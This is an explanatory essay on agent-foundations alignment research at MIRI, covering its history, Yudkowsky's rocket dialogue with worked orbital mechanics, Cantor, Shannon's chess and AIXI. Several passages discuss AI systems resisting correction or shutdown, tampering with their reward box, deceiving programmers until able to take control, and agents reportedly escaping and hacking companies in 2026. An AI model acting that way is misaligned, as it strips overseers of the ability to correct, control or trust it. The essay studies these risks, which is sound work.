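# What agent-foundations researchers mean by a principled understanding of alignment

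## The researchers, their terms and the problem they set themselves

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to define agents, goals, reasoning and optimization mathematically, to help make very capable AI systems safe. It developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California. Alignment is roughly the task of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the field's best-known researchers think nobody yet understands it in the way a safe superintelligence would require. They want a principled understanding, which means knowing exactly what problem a system must solve and why it will solve it. They don't think a long record of good behaviour would be enough, and want this understanding to come from laws that hold at any level of capability and can guide design.

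### How engineers make AI systems today

The complaint starts from how companies build AI. Programmers decide what each part of ordinary software does. But a modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turn an input into an output, and nobody picks those numbers one by one. Instead, engineers write a training procedure that runs the network on data, scores the result, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The procedure usually calculates the shifts by gradient descent. The finished network may work very well without anyone having written down how it works.

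*The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI that Bensinger and colleagues wrote for MIRI, describes such systems as "grown" rather than designed. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told a television interviewer that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which was a bit like designing the principle of evolution. Hinton said of the resulting networks that "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things."

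Bensinger and colleagues grant that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who work out the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations (the values it computes as it runs), have made some progress. But they also quote two people close to that work, both writing in June 2024. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought it accurate to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it absurd to go from "making progress" to "on top of this". Those remarks are more than two years old. Gao and Nanda were also denying only that researchers understand networks in general, which is compatible with knowing a good deal about particular mechanisms.

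### Alignment, superintelligence, agents and optimization

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) define the term similarly in MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". "Reliably" is the most important word in the definition, since a system can behave well in every test so far and still not be aligned. Bensinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of picking the right goal for the system, and inner alignment is the problem of getting any particular goal into it at all. They consider inner alignment more basic, because choosing the right goal helps little if a developer can't get it into the system.

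A superintelligence is an AI system better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats every human player but is far from a superintelligence because it can only play chess.

The chess engine Stockfish illustrates what the field means by an agent, which is a system that models its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes over others. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. None of this requires feelings or desires. But Stockfish models only a chessboard, and the researchers worry about agents that model the world. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda and later led MIRI, pointed out in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that nobody can yet say precisely what the difference is. A correct picture of reality cannot be the test,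 because ancient hunters reasoned well about the real world without knowing that physical equations describe it.

Optimization is a search or selection that pushes outcomes towards the top of some ranking, and more optimization means a harder push. Gradient descent and natural selection are both examples. Soares and Fallenstein retell a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell that shows why optimization makes people nervous. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The resulting design used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It scored well on the experimenters' ranking. A search run in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant could not have found this design, because the simulation would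 have had no nearby computers in it.

The researchers are dissatisfied with these working definitions. Soares admitted in 2018 that if pressed to explain "optimization", or what it means to "aim" it, he would have to be careful to avoid "spouting nonsense". Much of the programme is an attempt to replace such words with something exact.

### Why the first failure matters so much

Engineers normally learn from failure by building a thing, watching it break and building a better one. This works for today's AI systems, which people can shut down and modify. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it may stop working for a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and controls more resources, so such a system would have reason to resist correction. It might also be able to do so, by acquiring new hardware, altering its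 own software or creating other agents. Bensinger and colleagues add that many of the relevant problems do not appear at lower levels of capability, where mistakes are survivable, so developers must solve them on the "first critical try". If they are right, nobody can undo the first failure, and developers must get the knowledge they need beforehand, by some means other than trial and error. Recent accidents do little to settle whether they are right. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and in July hacked other companies. People could still investigate and try again. A sceptic can count that in favour of trial and error, but anyone who accepts the argument would also expect people to recover from accidents with systems that had not yet reached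 the dangerous level.

### Who the researchers are

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into this assumption and decided it was completely wrong. The institute turned to alignment around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community of people interested in risks from smarter-than-human AI, and made technical research its focus in 2013.

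The 2014 agenda by Soares and Benya Fallenstein came out of that change. It covers six topics: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent (realistic world-models), what makes a decision good (decision theory), how to reason about logical facts one has not had time to work out (logical uncertainty), how to reason about a smarter successor (Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge), how to design agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and accept correction (error tolerance), and how an agent could learn what to value (value specification).

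Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular more than with AI in general. They did not offer the list as a complete account of what safety needs. They left out program verification, for instance, because plenty of people already worked on it, though they thought it "absolutely crucial" for reliable software. They also wanted problems that humans could not safely hand over to AI. A capable system might make solid contributions to computer vision whatever its goals were, but a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a bad choice for removing such incentives.

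Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both at MIRI until 2024, wrote "Embedded Agency", an account of agents that are smaller than their environment, have no sharp boundary with it and must reason about themselves. Garrabrant later developed Cartesian frames, a framework where the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy, with Alex Appel, developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not match any hypothesis the reasoner can consider. John Wentworth, who works independently, studies whether very different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts.

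The researchers disagree even on whether the work is worth attempting now. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the people who result. Lisa Thiergart disagreed in the same 2024 document. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that it should keep a substantial focus on research, with more empirical work. One reader replied to the announcement that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, and that this was weak grounds for despair. The reader noted that physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all shared a wrong idea of space and time.

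### From the 2014 agenda to 2026

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations, and explained it in its 2018 update. The older problems required an unusual kind of mathematician, but the new work also had room for good engineers, who would write software to test the researchers' intuitions. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with an optimization method that was as widely applicable and whose workings people could understand from the start. Soares acknowledged that the new algorithms would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". MIRI measured success by deconfusion, its word for becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" illustrates the same idea. MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results by default, so outsiders had very little of the work to evaluate.

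Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue making it their main effort. Part of the reason was that they expected very capable AI to arrive before the work could produce useful results. Soares could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The episode therefore doesn't show that new foundations are impossible, only that a well-funded attempt at them (MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 on all its work) produced too little in about four years to keep its leaders committed to it. The older, more theoretical line of research continued, and the same update singles out Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the year's most interesting public work.

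The larger break came in January 2024, when MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers had expected human-level general AI in less than ten years. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* repeats the reasoning, and its *2024 Communications Strategy* states the new objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI kept the same standard for alignment and still said that humanity's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems was far below what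 the task was likely to need. But it no longer expected anyone to close the gap in time, and it sought a halt to development to allow more time.

The agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI praised the team's work and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Some readers found this odd, since a pause in AI development is only useful if someone uses it to solve the alignment problem. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and thought it was good that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders weren't hopeful enough to keep supporting it themselves.

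MIRI's output has changed a lot since then. Its 2025 fundraising appeal contrasts its earlier alignment papers with its recent work on technical governance and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Soares, now MIRI's president, spends his time on public warnings. In October 2026 he said humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

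The research has moved to individuals and small groups. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski reported having been out of a job for a little over a month and planned to continue much the same work more openly, having come to think that secrecy had slowed it down. The work centres on "tiling" agents and the conditions under which an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. Demski treats this as a question of trust, because the agent has to rely on a successor that may be smarter than it is and whose actions it cannot predict in detail. By January 2026, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), grants and donations had covered both 2025 and 2026, and two papers had appeared. The first treats self-modification as a special class of action with known and certain effects. The second gives every action some chance of disrupting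 the agent's reasoning. Demski's main hope for further progress is "Condensation", a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, which might allow definitions of agency and alignment that still apply when a system changes how it divides the world into concepts.

The community is small. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, organised by a group called Iliad and planned for about 35 people.

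Some researchers outside this circle now make nearly the same demand. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, has founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. They hold that testing finds failures but cannot show that important kinds of failure are absent, and they want designers to define safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. Their model is modern cryptography, which replaced a long cycle of broken and patched ciphers with exact definitions of security. RESI's founders have described the programme but have not yet settled the topics of its working groups.

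## The imagined Moon flight in "The Rocket Alignment Problem"

"The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published in 2018, is a piece of fiction in which Eliezer Yudkowsky explains what kind of knowledge he thinks alignment lacks. It is set in a world where people build aircraft but have never discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso, who follows aircraft design, is sceptical of the fuss about "spaceplanes" and assumes that the Sun goes round the Earth. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, says that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon.

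### What Beth and Alfonso argue about

Alfonso guesses that Beth's institute is worried about high winds, bad people getting hold of rockets, or the evil spirits that newspapers describe taking over spaceplanes. Beth says it hardly matters who launches a rocket if nobody can aim one. She expects a rocket pointed at the Moon not to get there. She can't prove this, because the realistic calculation is far too hard for anyone to do. But her colleagues have tried much simpler versions, with no air and rockets that fly in straight lines, and even these suggest that pointing a rocket at the Moon and launching it will fail.

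One of the institute's projects is the "tiling positions" problem, which is how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, passing through its starting point on each orbit. Alfonso finds this absurd, since nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees that nobody will, but she uses cannonballs because people have calculated their paths since the sixteenth century, so she can at least work out exactly how one hits the ground. A real rocket's acceleration keeps changing, and her colleagues can't even prove that such a rocket won't fly round the Earth in a square. She says that anyone who could land softly on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, "so the fact that we can't solve it is alarming".

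Another project, "logical undiscreteness", is about how to get a position from a changing acceleration. Beth's colleagues add up more and more arrows that are smaller and smaller, a method modern readers will recognise as calculus. Alfonso imagines a pilot at the window who is short of tiny arrows, but Beth needs the method just to describe a curved path.

Alfonso suggests that the pilot could steer on the way or aim ahead of the Moon, or that the designers could add fins. When Beth asks what path his rocket would follow, he answers, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon."

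### What the story stands for

Yudkowsky leaves most of the AI counterparts for the reader to work out. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (Soares 2015), which grew out of an early draft of the dialogue, explains several of them, and the rest are fairly easy to infer.

| In the dialogue | In AI |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and spaceplanes | Today's AI methods and the systems people expect to build with them |
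| Evil spirits in the engines | Stories about machines that turn wicked |
| Fins that steady a craft in the wind | Everyday safety engineering |
| A detailed map of the Moon | A detailed account of human values |
| A cannonball that keeps circling the Earth | "Tiling" agents, whose successors keep the properties that make them safe |
| "Logical undiscreteness" | Logical uncertainty |
| Steering fins that fail at great height | Ways of correcting an AI system that fail once it is very capable |
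| A perfectly round Earth with no air | Toy models that leave out most practical difficulties |

Logical uncertainty most closely matches Beth's need for mathematics that can describe curves. The usual theories of a rational agent assume that it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it would never have to calculate whether some enormous number is prime. No real machine knows all those consequences. Soares explained that MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that could describe real machines, and that they did not have in mind a particular disaster caused by an AI system mishandling logical uncertainty.

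The analogy between cannonballs and tiling agents is looser and partly a pun. Beth would learn something from almost any path she could calculate, and repetition has no special importance for her. But an AI system that rewrites itself needs to preserve certain properties each time.

### The numbers Beth lacks

With Newton's mechanics it takes only a few lines to check Beth's suspicions. NASA gives the Moon's average speed along its orbit as 3,680.5 km per hour and its average distance from the Earth as 384,400 km. During a three-day flight the Moon therefore travels

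3,680.5 × 72 ≈ 265,000 km,

which is about 76 times its own width. A rocket that flew straight to where the Moon was at launch would find nothing there.

Alfonso's improved plan is to aim where the Moon will be. He therefore has to know how long the flight will take, which depends on the launch speed in a way he would be unlikely to guess. In a simplified case, a rocket gets all its speed at the ground, goes straight up, and is affected by neither the air nor the Moon's gravity. At 11.09 km per second, it barely reaches the Moon's orbit, and takes nearly five days. At 11.19 km per second, less than 1% faster, it takes about two days. The Moon moves roughly 250,000 km between those two arrival times. If the rocket starts 1% slower than 11.09 km per second, it falls back before it is halfway.

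The cannonball problem has a neater answer. Newton himself imagined firing a projectile from a high mountain on an airless Earth. A slow shot lands nearby and a faster one lands further off, until at some speed the ground curves away as quickly as the projectile drops. Gravity pulls a ball of mass m with a force GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. To keep the ball moving in a circle at speed v takes a force mv²/r. The ball stays in a circular orbit if the two are equal:

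GMm/r² = mv²/r, so v = √(GM/r).

For the Earth, GM is about 398,600 km³/s², and r at the surface is 6,371 km, so v is about 7.9 km per second. As a check, a dropped ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface also curves down 4.9 metres over 7.9 km.

Beth now has a target speed, and she knows she can ignore two things. The mass m has cancelled out, so a lead ball and a wooden one need the same speed. Compass direction doesn't matter either, as long as this ideal Earth doesn't spin.

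She can also work out how much error is acceptable. If the ball leaves horizontally at k times the circular speed, the far side of its orbit is r × k²/(2 − k²) from the Earth's centre. A ball that is 1% too fast (k = 1.01) rises to about 260 km above the ground and comes back round. For a ball that is 1% too slow, the far side would be about 250 km underground, so the ball hits the Earth. A ball fired from ground level therefore can't be slow at all, but it can be up to 41% too fast without leaving the Earth for good. Raising the cannon adds some margin on the slow side. Fired from 260 km up, the ball can be about 1% slow and still clear the ground.

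The formula also applies to natural orbits. With the Moon's distance as r, it gives an orbital speed of about 3,670 km per hour, within half a percent of NASA's figure. Beth had complained that a civilisation unable to explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun had no hope of landing on the Moon. The same explanation applies to the Earth's orbit around the Sun, with the Sun's mass in place of the Earth's.

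### What Beth asks for

Beth asks Alfonso only for "a sketch for how a simplified version of your rocket could move". She accepts that nobody can predict every gust of wind, that a pilot will have to steer and that no theorem can guarantee a physical event. But the sketch has to be definite enough that Alfonso can't say he meant something else whenever someone finds a flaw. Other people can then check what the design would do in a given situation and suggest repairs. She says that nobody can prove the inventors of vague designs wrong, and that a field can't accumulate knowledge that way.

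Beth holds that a design might work in reality if people can argue rigorously that it should work in principle, and will not work if they have anything less. She estimates, without calculating, that a plausible-sounding plan that nobody has refuted has about a 0% chance of reaching the Moon. She might give 85% at best to a plan that everyone understands thoroughly and that seems certain to work in good conditions.

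Her case for the institute's work comes down to four premises:

1. A design will almost certainly miss if nobody can explain rigorously why it should work, even in simplified conditions.
2. Steering during the flight can't rescue a badly aimed rocket.
3. Anyone who could plan a real Moon flight could easily solve the cannonball problem, and nobody can solve it.
4. Simplified problems of this kind are a good way to gain the missing ability.

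### How well the premises hold up

Odds of about zero are fair for a literal Moon shot. The Moon covers roughly one part in 200,000 of the whole sky, so a random shot would nearly always miss even if the Moon stood still. The AI version of the premise requires good outcomes to be a similarly small target among all the things a powerful system might bring about, and Beth's story can't establish that. Some critics deny it, pointing out that developers can double the size of a neural network or its training data and usually get something that works, whereas a rocket with its fuel tanks doubled would blow up. Defenders answer that this is evidence about capability, and that a rocket can fly well and still miss the Moon. That seems right, but the size of the target is still unknown.

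Crude rules can also work better than Beth suggests. One reader noted that a spacecraft already circling the Earth can more or less reach the Moon by accelerating towards it as it rises over the horizon. But the craft must first get into orbit, which is the cannonball problem.

Beth is right that fins stop working at great height, because they push against air. But she only suspects this, and she puts off explaining why when Alfonso asks. Correction can still be useful. Beth herself says that a rocket on a good course can adjust it, and she mentions steering jets, which work without air. With the right theory, engineers know which kind of steering to install. The equivalent worry about AI is that a very capable system may resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein raised this worry in 2014, and the dialogue doesn't add to their reasons.

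One reader thought that someone could reach the Moon without being able to solve the cannonball problem. Engineers could collect flight data and fit a curve relating the Moon's position to the rocket's thrust, with no theory of gravitation. But a curve fitted to slow flights can be very wrong about fast ones. Without air, a projectile fired straight up at 1 km per second rises about 51 km, and at 2 km per second it rises about 210 km. These results suggest that height grows with the square of the speed, so a launch at 11.09 km per second should reach about 6,300 km. It actually reaches about 378,000 km. The only sign of this in the slow flights is a two or three percent departure from the pattern, which an experimenter could easily blame on the instruments. Curve-fitting would still succeed eventually if the engineers had enough fast rockets to lose.

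Whether a simplified problem helps depends on what it leaves out. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined this in *Extinction Risks from AI* with a rocket dispute of their own. Bob thinks Alice's rocket will miss because it points straight at the Moon, which will move before the rocket can get there. A very inaccurate model can still test Bob's argument, as long as it includes directions, a moving Moon and the time the flight takes. A model with a stationary Moon is useless here, and so, less obviously, is one that omits the Moon's diameter. Alice and Bob may have no better option than a rough model, since they too might live in a world without calculus.

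Kovarik and colleagues then asked what a model would need to test one argument that an AI system pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no side on whether the argument is correct. The model can't represent what people care about with built-in labels, such as two actions called "help" and "harm". The AI system in the model must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings. Any restrictions on the system must also be part of those surroundings, where it might tamper with them, unless the model includes another way for the system to get around them, such as copying itself or acting through people. Experts must also be able to solve the model to get rigorous results, but each of the other conditions seems to make it much more complicated.

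The cannonball problem is useful to Beth because it is simple enough to solve but still includes gravity, the part that matters. Nobody knows whether alignment has a problem like that, which is a serious difficulty for her method. Beth partly concedes this when she says that the orbit might turn out to be fundamental, "Or maybe not!" Soares likewise warned that early rocket theorists could have spent their time on the aether or Aristotelian physics, with no obvious sign that they had chosen badly.

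### Objections to the analogy

Alfonso could have told Beth to launch some rockets and see what happens. Beth would have no good answer within the story, because a rocket that misses the Moon does no great harm. The claim that failure would be catastrophic comes from Yudkowsky's other writing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says scientists could solve all the difficulties he lists if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that people will instead face them on the "first critical try", with poor tools. His example is that researchers built neural networks for decades with a fragile function called a sigmoid before they found that a far simpler one worked much better. He expects the first critical try to rely on similarly fragile methods.

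Even so, people who can't repeat the final step may still be able to experiment before it. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after years of test flights. One critic argued that the important question is how much getting the final step right the first time adds to the cost. An extra 10% would be manageable, but a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) calls extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient", because designers also need to know how a system searches for solutions and why it should produce only acceptable ones. The slow projectiles illustrate how tests can mislead, but they don't show that tests of smaller AI systems will mislead in the same way.

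Another objection is that everyone can see the Moon, whereas nobody can point to human values. Soares replied that choosing a landing site, which he called target selection, is a separate problem from reaching whichever site is chosen. To test the second problem without involving ethics, he asked whether anyone, given an enormously powerful computer, an internet connection, an automated factory and plenty of money, could program the computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2016), in *The AI Alignment Problem*, chose a smaller task and asked whether people could get an extremely capable agent to move one strawberry onto a plate safely if they could write down its preferences exactly. If they could not, people would fail even when the goal was clear. A defender in the discussion below Soares's essay listed several ways this could happen. The designers might not know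 how the system represents its goals, they might not realise that it has any, or the goals might stop being safe after the system changes itself.

That answers the objection about values, but I find no good reply in the dialogue or the essay to a related objection.

A rocket engineer who understands trajectories knows to adjust the direction and strength of the thrust. An AI system's behavior depends on its goals, what it perceives and how it reasons, so a perfect theory of its reasoning might still leave designers with nothing to adjust.

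Readers also tend to side with Beth because they know that Newton was right. Nobody knows whether agents obey laws as simple as those of gravity, or any general laws at all. Newton could draw on careful measurements of how the planets move, and some critics think researchers should likewise spend more time studying existing AI systems. Defenders answer that today's systems may be a small and peculiar sample of possible minds.

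Real Moon flights needed much more than mechanics. Newton published his laws in 1687, and no one walked on the Moon until 1969. In between, chemists had to find fuels that were powerful enough without exploding at random, and engineers needed new materials, precise machinery and radio. One commenter on Soares's essay compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers who knew only fire arrows but were working on the safety of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. The reply was that MIRI's work was more like studying calculus and gravity at that time, which would have been hard but far more feasible. Soares called safety engineering indispensable, and saw no reason to halt a space programme until physicists had a perfect theory of gravity. MIRI's later call to halt frontier AI is compatible with this, since its leaders think no one has yet done for alignment what Newton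 did for mechanics.

Yudkowsky's defenders say critics often ask too much of the analogy. It describes the kind of work he thinks is missing, and evidence that AI is really in the position the story describes has to come from elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the analogy in this limited way. They cite the rocket story to explain why they mostly don't try to connect each research problem to a specific AI failure. They see their work as closer to science, which starts from curiosity and confusion, than to engineering, which works backwards from what a system needs. They leave aside the long debate over whether AI developers will need these particular insights.

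One reader said the dialogue was the first thing that made clear why MIRI studied tiling agents and decision theory. Another, who was just learning about MIRI's research, came away less convinced of its value, partly because they thought real AI researchers were probably much more competent than Alfonso.

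## What counts as understanding a problem

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein define a formal understanding of an AI system as knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and precisely why this particular system should solve it. Researchers cannot get either kind of knowledge from extensive testing combined with a gut feeling that the good behaviour will continue.

People have both kinds of knowledge about sorting a list of numbers. A careless programmer might define the problem as producing a list where no number is smaller than the one before it. That definition is precise but wrong, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The right definition adds that the output must contain exactly the numbers that went in. The programmer can then explain why a particular method works. One common method splits the list in half, sorts each half the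 same way, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. If both halves are in order, the merged list is too, and a list of one number is always in order, so the programmer knows the method works for a list of any length without having to test it on a billion numbers.

Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could explain why a superintelligence works until practical designs existed. But they thought researchers could start defining the problem immediately, and that leaving this to an AI system would be risky. People can ask a machine for faster approximations of Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, because they know exactly what the machine should approximate. Before probability theory existed, they could only have asked for "good ways" to revise their confidence, and would have struggled to judge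 the answer.

### Infinity before and after Cantor

Sometimes people are too confused about a subject to define the problem. Deconfusion is meant to get them past this stage, and MIRI's main example is infinity. In 1700 the best mathematicians had no good answer to a question that a ten-year-old might ask: if eight plus infinity equals infinity, does subtracting infinity from both sides show that eight equals zero?

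Georg Cantor dealt with this in the late nineteenth century by defining two collections as the same size if someone can pair off their members with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on forever. Everything has a partner, so adding eight objects leaves the size unchanged.

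The child's argument fails at the subtraction, because "infinity minus infinity" has no single value. If you remove every number above 8, you have removed infinitely many numbers and eight are left. If you remove the even numbers instead, you have again removed infinitely many, but infinitely many are left. Cantor also used his definition to prove that the points on a line can't be paired off with the whole numbers, so some infinities are larger than others.

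In an example MIRI published under his name, Soares understood infinity better at 20 than anyone did in 1700, though he was not a better mathematician than they were. People can pass clear concepts on to each other. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines.

Anyone can check Cantor's proofs, but it is harder to tell whether alignment researchers have become less confused. MIRI conceded that people would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. People can also feel that they understand a subject when they don't, so the field needs a test of understanding that they can fail.

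### Chess on an unlimited computer

One such test, which Soares described in *MIRI's Approach*, is whether you could write a program that solves your problem if you had a computer the size of Jupiter. A fully specified program that would work with unlimited computing power is called an in-principle solution, even if nobody could ever run it.

In 1836, nobody knew how to solve chess even in principle. That year, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no particular move has to follow from a position, and the opponent may do something unexpected.

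In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly. Give every finished game a value of 1 if White won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black won. Then work backwards:

- If it is White's turn, the value of a position is the highest value among the positions White can move to.
- If it is Black's turn, it is the lowest value among the positions Black can move to.

The rules of chess eventually force a draw when a game stops making progress, so every game ends and the calculation does too. The machine then chooses a move that leads to the best value. This answers Poe because the calculation covers every possible reply, so it doesn't depend on predicting the opponent's move, and each of its steps follows necessarily from the one before.

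Shannon estimated that there were around 10^120 possible games, far too many to check, and no computer beat the world champion until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. But programmers could use his definition to justify their shortcuts. Suppose a program playing White has already found a move that guarantees a draw. It then examines a second move and finds that Black has a winning reply. It can ignore Black's other replies, because the second move is already worse than a draw. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a lot of work and never changes the answer. Other shortcuts, such as judging a position by counting the pieces, are riskier, but programmers still know what quantity they are estimating.

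The test shows whether someone can write down a program that would work on an unlimited computer and explain in advance why it would work. Someone who fails it may still manage to build a working system, because people can build things they don't understand, and evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. Any program that works on an ordinary computer would also work on an unlimited one, but someone can build such a program without being able to explain in advance why it would work.

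### AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter did for a very broad class of problems roughly what Shannon had done for chess. Hutter's ideal agent, now called AIXI, takes turns with an environment whose rules it doesn't know. On each turn it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible.

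AIXI treats every possible computer program as a guess about how the environment works. It throws out the programs that don't match what it has received so far, and gives the others more weight the shorter they are. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so an extra ten bits make a program count about a thousand times less. AIXI then plans ahead much as Shannon's program does, except that it takes a weighted average over what the environment might do, where Shannon's program assumes the opponent's best reply. If the last turn is turn m, then on turn t it picks the action a_t that achieves the maximum in

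max over a_t Σ over e_t … max over a_m Σ over e_m [(r_t + … + r_m) × Σ over q 2^−ℓ(q)].

Here e_t is everything the agent receives on turn t, r_t is the reward included in e_t, and q ranges over the programs that output exactly e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m.

Hutter said the model's major drawback is that no computer can calculate this, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them. But he also described a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, which takes about t × 2^l steps per decision. For l = 100, that means trying more than 10^30 programs, which is impossible in practice but possible for an unlimited computer.

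In this sense, people knew how to solve computer vision and language in principle long before they could do either well. Soares imagined a box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A limited version of AIXI connected to the box would become very good at answering. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, calls this kind of ideal agent the "theoretically well understood" endpoint of machine intelligence. That description is reasonable if the problem is how to maximize reward.

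But Soares's box has to be indestructible. AIXI picks whatever actions lead to a high score, however they produce it, so if it could break the box open and set the score to the maximum, it probably would. Soares and Fallenstein expected the same of any agent that is extremely good at maximizing reward. They thought that punishing such an agent for tampering would teach it to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to take control. An exact solution to the wrong problem, such as maximizing reward, would therefore be dangerous.

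### Where the diamond program breaks off

Soares's diamond task, which asks for a program that makes as much diamond as possible, replaces reward with a goal about the world. The goal itself is easy to define, since diamond consists of carbon atoms that each have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. In rough outline, the program would have to do three things:

1. Use its observations to build a model of the world.
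2. Predict what would happen under each available plan.
3. Count the diamond in each predicted future and carry out the plan that produces the most.

AIXI's method for the first step is to find programs that correctly predict the data from a sensor, such as a webcam. One of those programs might contain a simulation of every atom on Earth, but it could store the atoms in any format, and there is no general way to find them. So when the programmer has to write a function that counts diamonds in the third step, they don't know where in the program the function should look. Counting diamonds in the webcam's images instead doesn't work, because the best plan would then be to put a picture of diamonds in front of the webcam.

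*Ontology identification*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, works through an attempt to fix this. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei or quantum mechanics. They restrict the agent to models made of atoms, each labelled with its type and the atoms it is bonded to. They can then write the missing function, which counts the carbon atoms (type 6) bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

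The real world is not made of indivisible atoms, and the agent will eventually see the results of quantum experiments. Every model it can consider is made of such atoms, so the simplest one that fits the evidence contains a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on the real one.

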